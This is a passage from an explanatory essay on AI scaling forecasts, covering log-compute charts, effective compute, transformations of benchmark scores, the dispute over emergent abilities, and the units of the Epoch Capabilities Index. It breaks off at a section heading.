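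Ord calls these log-x charts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he argues that readers have misread them as healthy progress. A straight line on such a chart has the equation y = a + b·log₁₀ C. Solving it for compute gives

C = 10^((y − a)/b)

so each further gain of b points costs ten times as much as the one before. A logarithmic vertical axis, as in the familiar chart of Moore's law, makes exponential growth in output look merely steady. A logarithmic horizontal axis does the same to exponential growth in cost.

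Brute force typically needs rapidly increasing compute to keep improving results. Ord points to an experiment in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their results also formed nearly straight lines on charts with a logarithmic x-axis, at least between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the published charts aren't enough to confirm it. Other OpenAI figures give some idea of how much accuracy extra compute adds. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per question and 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers.

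Ord's arithmetic in *The Scaling Paradox* is correct, but whether compute grows exponentially depends on the vertical scale. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, compute then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which is extremely steep but polynomial. If he had used the negative logarithm of the loss instead, the same law would have made compute grow exponentially. On either scale, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute, because changing the scale doesn't change the compute ratio between two given levels of performance.

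One reply is that budgets and efficiency also grow exponentially. Ord himself cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four each year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. A 90-fold increase takes 3.2 years at four times a year and 1.8 years at the combined rate of twelve. As long as those rates last, gains can stay equal from year to year even though the compute they require rises exponentially.

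The value of the results may also grow by multiplication. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input, or the slope on logarithmic axes. If 90 times more compute makes a model 90 times more valuable, the elasticity is 1. If it makes the model ten times more valuable, the elasticity is about 0.5, and the average value per unit of compute falls to a ninth of what it was.

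Ord accepts that financial returns could scale much better than technical measures of quality, and that companies had a lot of room to increase their spending. But loss curves and exam scores don't measure financial returns, so plotting them against compute on a logarithmic axis can't show whether the returns justify the spending. Answering that question requires separate economic evidence.

### When the calendar can replace log compute

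Many forecasts put dates on the horizontal axis where a scaling law would have compute. The two are interchangeable under one condition. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a constant factor g each year, then C = C₀·g^t after t years, and

log C = log C₀ + t·log g

When compute grows as C₀·g^t, its logarithm is an affine function of t, so any straight line in log compute is also a straight line in calendar time, and both give the same forecast. Putting this growth into the scaling law gives L − E = A·C₀^(−α)·g^(−αt), so the reducible loss, L − E, halves every ln 2/(α·ln g) years. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth factor of 4.1 a year for the compute of notable models. With α = 0.154, the reducible loss halves every 3.2 years from compute growth alone.

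The equivalence breaks down when g changes. Suppose a capability score rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute. While compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the score rises by 0.61 units a year. If growth then drops to twofold a year, a line fitted against dates still predicts a gain of 3.1 units over the next five years, while a line fitted against log compute predicts 1.5. Both lines fit the earlier data equally well, so the forecaster has to decide on other grounds whether the score depends on time or compute.

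Reasoning models may be a real example. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes a scenario in which compute for reasoning training first grows much faster than total training compute, then slows to the overall rate of about four times a year. Epoch AI expects that progress may slow then too. A line fitted to performance against release date during the fast period would overestimate later performance, even if performance kept the same relation to the logarithm of reasoning compute throughout.

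The growth factor also depends on which models the forecaster counts. Gundlach and colleagues take theirs from notable models in general, and say that following only the best-performing model at each date gives a steeper path. The number of tenfold steps in a year therefore depends on the sample.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They give the example of GPT-2's loss, which took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute multiplies the actual compute by such an efficiency factor M, measured against a reference year. On a logarithmic axis the product becomes a sum:

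log(effective compute) = log C + log M

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms contribute 0.48.

Fogelson and colleagues use effective compute to ask whether leading developers will pull away from those with fixed budgets. The answer depends on whether the vertical axis shows reducible loss or its logarithm. Suppose a leader and a developer with a fixed budget both start with a reducible loss of 1.0. Algorithmic progress triples effective compute for both every year, and the leader also quadruples its physical compute every year. With α = 0.154, the difference between their losses grows to about 0.29 in the fourth year, falls to 0.16 by the tenth and then shrinks towards zero. The difference between the logarithms of their reducible losses grows by 0.21 every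 year. Choosing between the two measures requires judging whether equal reductions in loss or equal percentage reductions matter more in practice.

All of this treats M as a single number for each year. That is justified only if the old and new algorithms have the same exponent, so that their lines of log reducible loss against log compute run parallel and the horizontal gap between them is the same everywhere. If the exponents differ, the ratio of the compute they need to reach a reducible loss R is

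M(R) ∝ R^(1/α_new − 1/α_old)

When the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the power is negative and M grows as the loss falls.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) considered letting exponents improve over time but left this out of their main model. When they included it, the fitted rates of change were very small, around 0.001 to 0.01. They used published results from many models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

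Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and the earlier LSTMs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found that the two designs had different scaling exponents. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. They then included the shift to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data, along with several smaller improvements, and extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on their trend for notable models. They estimated a total gain in compute efficiency of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers and the shift to Chinchilla's balance, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

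The 3,360 is much less certain than the 7.9 or the 29. It is extrapolated from small experiments by several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTM could narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The evidence that M depends on scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of M at large scale.

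Ord argues that algorithmic progress merely moves the curve on a log-x chart to the left, and that a steeper slope would be more impressive. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, switching from LSTMs to transformers steepened the slope for loss. But removing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed the exponent, so those improvements fit Ord's description.

The choice of reference algorithm can be as important as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Developers could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in this sense without discovering anything new.

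This weakens the case for the usual method of forecasting compute and efficiency separately and multiplying the results. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in training compute fell to twofold, the usual method would predict sixfold growth in effective compute. But if part of the efficiency gain came from running the same algorithms at larger scale, that part would shrink too, and effective compute would grow less than sixfold.

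## Converting benchmark scores and error rates

Most published results for AI systems are percentages of questions answered correctly, and a forecaster can write each percentage in several ways. The table does this for five invented models. The error rate is 1 minus the accuracy, and the logit is the log-odds, as before. Log₁₀(1/error) is roughly what engineers call the number of nines, since it equals 1 at 90% accuracy, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

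| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Error rate | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Logit | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| log₁₀(1/error) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Measured in accuracy, progress nearly stops after model C, with successive gains of 40, 40, 9 and 0.9 percentage points. Measured in logits, progress is nearly steady throughout. Measured in log(1/error), it speeds up and then holds steady at a tenfold reduction in error per model.

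The logit and log(1/error) are nearly equal at high accuracy, where the odds p/(1−p) are close to 1/(1−p), but they differ at low accuracy. Going from 1% to 10% accuracy adds 2.4 logits but only 0.04 nines (log₁₀(1/error)), because the error rate only falls from 99% to 90%.

Both scales magnify noise near a perfect score. On a 500-question test, 99.8% means one wrong answer, and a model with no wrong answers has an infinite value on either scale. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 99% and its log₁₀(1/error) stays at 2. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so it makes sense to use a logit with limits at 25% and 100%. That logit is undefined for a model that scores slightly below chance.

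### How steady progress on tokens becomes a jump in answers

Suppose an answer has T tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p^T. With T = 100, raising p by less than one percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.999, raises the chance that the whole answer is right from about 37% to about 90%.

In the next table, the error per token halves with each column. If that error follows a power law in compute, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the columns are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis.

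| Error per token | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 1 token | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Correct answers, 10 tokens | 17% | 43% | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Correct answers, 100 tokens | 0.00% | 0.02% | 1.7% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

On a 500-question test with 100-token answers, the seven models' expected numbers of correct answers are 0, 0, 8, 66, 183, 303 and 389. Someone who saw only the first two scores would see no progress, even though the error per token had halved.

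Longer answers do not make the climb any steeper on this axis. Write p as e^(−L), where L is the loss per token, and suppose that L = A·C^(−α) with no floor. Then

accuracy = e^(−TL) = exp(−T·A·C^(−α))

T appears only multiplied by A, so a larger T shifts the same S-shaped curve to the right. An answer ten times as long needs 3.3 more halvings of the loss, so the bottom row of the table roughly repeats the row above it three columns later. The 100-token task looks surprising because the flat start of its curve falls within the range of models that people have built, whereas the flat start for a one-token task lies below the smallest of them.

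Fogelson and colleagues identify this as a Gompertz curve and suggest that it explains why S-shaped curves in log compute fit benchmark scores well. The curve implies that the logit is only approximately the right transformation. Taking logarithms twice gives ln(−ln accuracy) = ln(TA) − α ln C, which is exactly linear in ln C, whereas the logit of accuracy is not. A least-squares line fitted to the logits of the scores 13%, 37% and 61% predicts 84%, 94% and 98% for the next three halvings. The formula gives 78%, 88% and 94%, so by the third halving the logit line understates the error rate by a factor of three.

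Token errors are not really independent. If 1% of tokens are wrong but all of them fall in the same 1% of answers, the model gets 99% of its answers right, not the 37% that independent errors would give for 100-token answers. Any forecast of answer accuracy from the per-token error rate therefore depends on how errors cluster.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This would be a serious problem for trend forecasting, and for safety if the ability is dangerous.

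Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and tests with too few questions, while the models improved smoothly. They gave four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two arithmetic tasks: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^T predicts.

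Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a hand-annotated list of claimed cases, over 92% used either exact string match, which gives credit only for identical text, or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since a widely used metric will appear in many claimed cases even if it doesn't produce emergence. A better test used the public outputs of Google's LaMDA models. The models' jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

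Changing the metric also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that reconstruct pictures were made larger, their squared error fell smoothly. When scored by how many pictures they reconstructed to within a fixed tolerance, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Chance may explain some of the remaining cases. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although those figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for some jumps to appear by chance. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

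One reply is that complete success may be what matters. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, even if its edit distance from the correct answer has fallen. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. But this doesn't change the advice to forecasters. Someone who cares only about complete answers should still measure p, because p improves while accuracy stays at zero. Converting a forecast of p into a date is difficult, since getting T wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by the time the error rate takes to halve.

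In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their training loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

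The p^T effect cannot explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because each answer is a single choice among four options. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, at about 0.4 percentage points for 14,042 questions. To test the remaining explanation, all-or-nothing grading, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and separately using the Brier score. Neither measure improved on guessing until the loss fell below the threshold.

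The Brier score, where lower is better, can show a large, smooth improvement before a model has learned anything about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score fall before the threshold, but not below 0.75. They then reinterpreted the LaMDA results and argued that only the largest model beat guessing there, which would mean that the jump remained after the change of metric. Their argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the score.

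They make a similar point about earlier work in which the probability of correct answers rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The probability of the wrong options rose too, and the two diverged only at the end of training. A continuous metric can be smooth because it tracks something other than the ability it is meant to measure.

Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then bend upward rather than leap, which supports the claim that some abilities are unpredictable better than the claim that they arrive suddenly. The flat stretch alone makes forecasting difficult, because equal scores stay equal on every scale and no increasing transformation can turn them into a slope. But Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics on only two of the four benchmarks, and the p^T effect could still explain the bend on GSM8K, where a solution takes many steps. The value 2.2 is also specific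 to their training text and tokeniser, and they warn that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others. In one case that remains, the results of training runs that differ only in random seed fall into two groups instead of scattering around one average.

### How often a transformed score follows a line

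If benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve in log compute, a forecaster can fit the curve to small models' scores and use it to predict those of large ones. Owen (2024) fitted such curves to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted scaling laws without training any models. They converted the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to logits and extracted the few dimensions that account for most of the variation. In their account, these dimensions represent underlying capabilities that grow with compute by the same law in every model family, but some families use compute more efficiently than others. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from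 small models, and that simpler benchmarks predict how well models such as GPT-4 perform on multi-step agent tasks. These results are good evidence that the method works on the tasks they chose, but they do not show how many other tasks it would work on.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to count them. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked whether the scores fit

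y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x measures how well the model predicts held-out text. This becomes a straight line once the forecaster replaces x with e^(cx). They judged 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, to follow such a line. Of the other 28, nine had no trend, seven were too noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse with scale, and two improved in a sudden S-shape.

The text used to measure loss on the horizontal axis can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On the reading benchmark CoQA, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Training loss is therefore not a neutral scale for comparing models trained on different data.

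The same task also behaved differently in different studies. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no visible trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range. Some of the tasks without a trend may therefore have one outside the observed range, as the MMLU results of Du and colleagues suggest.

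The 39% figure is inexact because Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots by eye, without a numerical cut-off. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to sort the same 46 plots, with prompts that gave different interpretations of "roughly linear after transformation". His summary gives a range of 3 to 27 predictable tasks, although his table goes up to 30.

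| Rater | Predictable tasks out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | 18 |
| o3, very strict prompt | 3 |
| o3, prompt with the published definition, run 1 | 24 |
| o3, the same prompt, run 2 | 30 |
| o3, another prompt based on that definition | 23 |

Robertson's raters were all versions of one AI model, so he did not measure disagreement between people, despite his paper's title. Two runs of the same prompt differed by six tasks, which reflects instability in the rater rather than ambiguity in the definition. Still, every run rejected the nine tasks without a trend and the four that got worse with scale. At least 13 of the 46 tasks (28%) therefore fail under any of these readings, and the dispute is over the other 33.

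Robertson recommends a numerical rule, such as an R² of at least 0.9. That would make the count reproducible, but R² is low whenever a score barely changes, even if "no change" is an accurate forecast. A more useful criterion would be the size of the forecast's errors on larger models left out of the fit.

Averaging adds a problem that no transformation of the final score can solve. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard. Over three successive models, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% to 100% on the easy half, and from 10% to 15% to 20% on the hard half. The average rises from 35% to 47.5% to 60%, a straight line that extrapolates to 72.5% for the next model. But the easy half cannot go above 100%, so if the hard half gains another five points, the average will be 62.5%. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, built a larger example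 with ten invented systems and 1,000 questions in two groups. A curve fitted to the average scores of the seven smallest systems missed the levelling off, while a small neural network that predicted scores question by question predicted it correctly. They acknowledge that the example is idealised, and that the groups in real benchmarks are much harder to identify.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

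The choice between accuracy and log(1/error) determines whether a fast-spending developer's lead over one on a fixed budget lasts, just as the choice between reducible loss and its logarithm does. Fogelson and colleagues prove general results about under which metrics the lead lasts.

They consider metrics P(C) that are differentiable and never fall as effective compute C rises. Both developers start at C₀. Shared progress in algorithms and hardware multiplies the effective compute of the fixed-budget developer by a each year, while the leader also spends more and so grows by a larger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if, for every C₀ and every b > a > 1,

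P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t grows

and "mighty" if the gap does not vanish.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek, meaning that the gap between two developers' scores eventually goes to zero. A score that never falls as compute grows and cannot pass a ceiling must approach some limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same limit. This holds for accuracy, win rates and the negative of the loss, however much faster the leader spends.

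Unbounded metrics can go either way. If P = log C, the gap is t·(log b − log a), which grows by the same amount every year. Taking the logarithm again gives P = log log C and a gap of

log(t·log b + log C₀) − log(t·log a + log C₀)

As t grows, the C₀ terms become negligible and the gap approaches log(log b / log a), a positive constant. For well-behaved unbounded metrics, the gap vanishes if and only if P(C) grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C goes to zero.

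Very little grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by a fixed amount each time a developer squares their compute. An unbounded metric can still be meek, as √(log log C) is, but any metric that rises in proportion to log C or to a positive power of C is mighty.

"Well-behaved" means that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. Without this condition, the theorem would fail for a metric that climbs in quick one-unit bursts spaced ever further apart. Such a metric could grow more slowly on average than log log C, yet the gap would return to a full unit whenever the leader had passed a burst and the other developer had not. The theorem would therefore not apply if new abilities kept emerging in this way.

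Fogelson and colleagues show that a metric is meek under exponential compute growth if and only if it is meek when compute grows as t^b and t^a, so the result does not depend on exponential growth. Replacing t with its logarithm turns the exponential case into the power-law case.

### Opposite policies from one pair of systems

On a benchmark with T-token answers, the error rate is roughly T times the reducible loss per token once that loss is small. Since reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−α), the error rate does too, and log(1/error) rises linearly with log C. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but converting it to log(1/error) gives a metric with no upper limit.

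The table assumes the same growth rates as Fogelson and colleagues, which are 3.8 times a year from shared progress and 11.4 times a year for the leader. Both developers start with 50% accuracy, and α is 0.154.

| Year | Leader's accuracy | Fixed-budget accuracy | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log₁₀(1/error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 63.2% | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 89.9% | 78.1% | 11.8 | 0.34 |
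| 10 | 98.4% | 91.5% | 6.8 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 99.96% | 98.9% | 1.1 | 1.47 |

If the gap in accuracy is what matters, restricting a rival's access to advanced chips only delays the rival, because shared progress eventually brings it to nearly the same score. Heavy spending also buys only a temporary lead. Dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, so regulators would have to watch all of them or enforce rules through the hardware. If the gap in log(1/error) is what matters, chip restrictions can preserve a lead for as long as the difference in growth lasts. Regulators then have only a few companies to supervise, but those companies may gain lasting power over everyone else.

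Both columns are valid, and choosing between them depends on how much each improvement matters to people, which more benchmark data would not settle. This is why Fogelson and colleagues call choosing a metric "a substantive decision". The bounded metric fits where harm begins at a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and the practical question is when cheap models will reach that level. Where harm grows with what a system can do, the same percentage can hide rising harm. In Fogelson and colleagues' example, a system misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases, and the harm per case multiplies by r each year. If ε halves every year while r is 3, a safety benchmark shows steady improvement even though expected harm rises by 50% a year.

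The theorems describe limits but don't give the time needed to approach them. In the table, the accuracy gap widens for more than four years and is still nearly seven points after ten years. Fogelson and colleagues note that a policymaker could spend a long time in a world that looks "mighty" even on a bounded metric. Leading companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow the shared progress that lets others catch up. The unbounded metric is also an idealisation, because mistakes in a benchmark's answer key put a ceiling on the measured log(1/error). The observed gap on that benchmark would therefore eventually close.

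Which of the two columns matters more can depend on how people use the systems. In year 20, someone who asks one question at a time would hardly notice the difference between 99.96% and 98.9%. Someone who needs 1,000 correct answers in a row would succeed 68% of the time with the leader's model and about once in 80,000 attempts with the other. Even that gap would eventually close, because the chance of 1,000 correct answers cannot exceed 100%, unless users keep lengthening the chain as the models become more reliable.

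## Combined capability indices and the meaning of their units

A benchmark can measure progress only from when models first beat guessing until they nearly solve it, often a few years or less. To track AI for longer, forecasters combine many benchmarks into an index that gives each system a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Assumptions in the statistical model behind these scores determine whether this 24-point gap represents as much progress as a 24-point gap elsewhere on the scale.

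### How Epoch AI estimates the index

The model consists of one equation:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Since σ is the inverse of the logit, the logit of the score is α_b(C_m − D_b). The equation comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In education an item is usually a single question, whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item.

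A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. An increase from 140 to 150 on the index should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

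Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the method needs models tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the older one, model A scores 50% (a logit of 0) and model X scores 88% (a logit of about 2), so X is about 2 units above A. On the newer one, X scores 27% (a logit of about −1) and model B scores 50%, so B is about 1 unit above X. B is therefore about 3 units above A, although A and B have no benchmark in common.

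Real scores are never this consistent, so the method fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model–benchmark pairs. Its fit minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

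The benchmark scores do not determine the zero point or the unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling every slope. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index (ECI) applies an affine change that sets these two models at 130 and 150. One of the paper's units is therefore about 24 ECI points, and its estimate of 0.55 units of frontier growth a year is about 13 points.

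Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. The new fit allows scores to vary most around 50% and less near 0% and 100%, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's range shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

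### How the link function sets the gaps

The link function σ is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, the conventional choice. Alternatives include the probit link, which uses the cumulative bell curve, and the complementary log-log link, ln(−ln(1−p)), which approaches 100% quickly. The log-log link, its mirror image, approaches 100% slowly.

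Suppose four models score 27%, 50%, 88% and 99% on one benchmark. The table gives the later gaps in capability as multiples of the gap between the first two models.

| Link | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Probit | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Log-log | 2.7 | 4.0 |

If the first three models came out a year apart, progress doubled in speed under the logistic link and sped up by about 40% under the complementary log-log link. The scores cannot show which link is right, because every link fits the scores on a single benchmark perfectly. The log-log link is a plausible choice because, if capability means the logarithm of compute, it gives the Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues use to explain benchmark scores.

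Having several benchmarks helps, because the same capabilities must then explain all the scores. But it helps only if the modeller restricts the shape of the curves. Replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D. The equation becomes

score = 1/(1 + (e^D/e^C)^α)

and every predicted score stays the same. A model that used to gain one unit a year now multiplies its capability by 2.7 a year. Other increasing functions would work too, each with a different curve for the benchmarks. The scores alone therefore determine only the order of the models, and the gaps come from insisting on a particular family of curves.

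| Type of model | Assumption about the curves | What the scores then determine |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | Logistic, with the same slope for every item | Gaps in log-odds, the same on every item |
| Two-parameter, including the ECI | One common shape, with a slope for each item | Relative sizes of gaps, if the shape is right |
| Non-parametric, such as Mokken scaling | Each curve rises with capability | Order only |

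In a Rasch model with a slope of 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question. On the ECI, the multiplier depends on the benchmark. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Gaps between ECI scores can be compared with one another only if all 41 benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only by a shift and a stretch. This is unlikely to be exactly true. For example, mistakes in an answer key make scores on a benchmark level off below 100%.

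### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strength

People who rate chess players already use both the plain and the exponentiated versions of this scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

s_A/(s_A + s_B)

The Elo system gives each player a rating R, and the same probability is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The two formulas are identical if s = 10^(R/400), so an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points, and multiplying it by ten adds 400. If a player gains 120 points a year, their Elo rating grows linearly while their strength grows exponentially.

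Bradley–Terry strength is measured on a ratio scale. A strength of zero means never winning, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Elo ratings have no such zero, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as strong as one rated 1,400. The Rasch model uses the same formula, with a question in place of the opponent. A system that correctly answers half of a set of equally hard questions has odds of 1 to 1, and one that correctly answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first system has twice the strength of the second.

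That doubling applies only to the odds on those questions. Whether the better system is also twice as capable is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for mathematics or programming than for chess, where being good mostly means winning games.

### Why the units may not measure capability

Gregory Lewis, a critic of AI metrics cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argued in 2026 that no current measure is an interval scale of AI capability. In his account, inferring capability from a benchmark takes two steps, first from the scores to the trait that produces them, such as a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and then from that trait to the ability people care about. Higher scores can indicate greater ability even when these connections are loose. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude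 that they are 50% better, because that would require both connections to be almost exact.

For the ECI, the first inference relies on the link function. Lewis considers the choice among the usual links a fairly minor problem. Even replacing each model's ECI score with its rank would change the overall picture little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models, because their designers want tests that separate current systems. If progress slowed while each new benchmark discriminated more finely over a narrower range, the two changes could cancel out and leave a straight line. The statistical model can distinguish this case from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

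Changing the statistical model does not remove the difficulty. A Rasch version, using benchmarks chosen to have equal slopes, could measure gaps in the log-odds of correct answers, but these might still distort differences in mathematical or coding ability. A non-parametric version would avoid the doubtful assumption about the shape of the curves, but it could not measure gaps.

Education researchers face the same problem in vertical scaling, which joins tests for different ages into one scale. Children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method, much as the gap between groups of pupils widened or shrank in Bond and Lang's work. The AI data are also thinner. Lewis points out that a human ability test may use hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people, while the ECI has around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many scores missing.

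The psychologist Joel Michell had already made the general objection to his own field. He argued that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence have a quantitative structure, build that assumption into their models and treat the output as measurement. He said they should instead test whether the structure exists.

Some versions of the assumption can be tested. If success depends only on capability minus difficulty, as in a Rasch model, then a benchmark that is easier than another for one system must be easier for every system. In Epoch AI's own example, the order reverses. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The two-parameter model allows this reversal by giving each benchmark its own slope, but gaps then lose the simple meaning they have in a Rasch model.

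Lewis's second inference is a problem for almost any measure of a broad ability, not just the ECI. How much it matters depends on the forecast. A forecaster who uses the index to predict benchmark scores can check those predictions without deciding what capability is, but using it to claim that AI in general is improving twice as fast requires both inferences to hold.

### The case for reading the units

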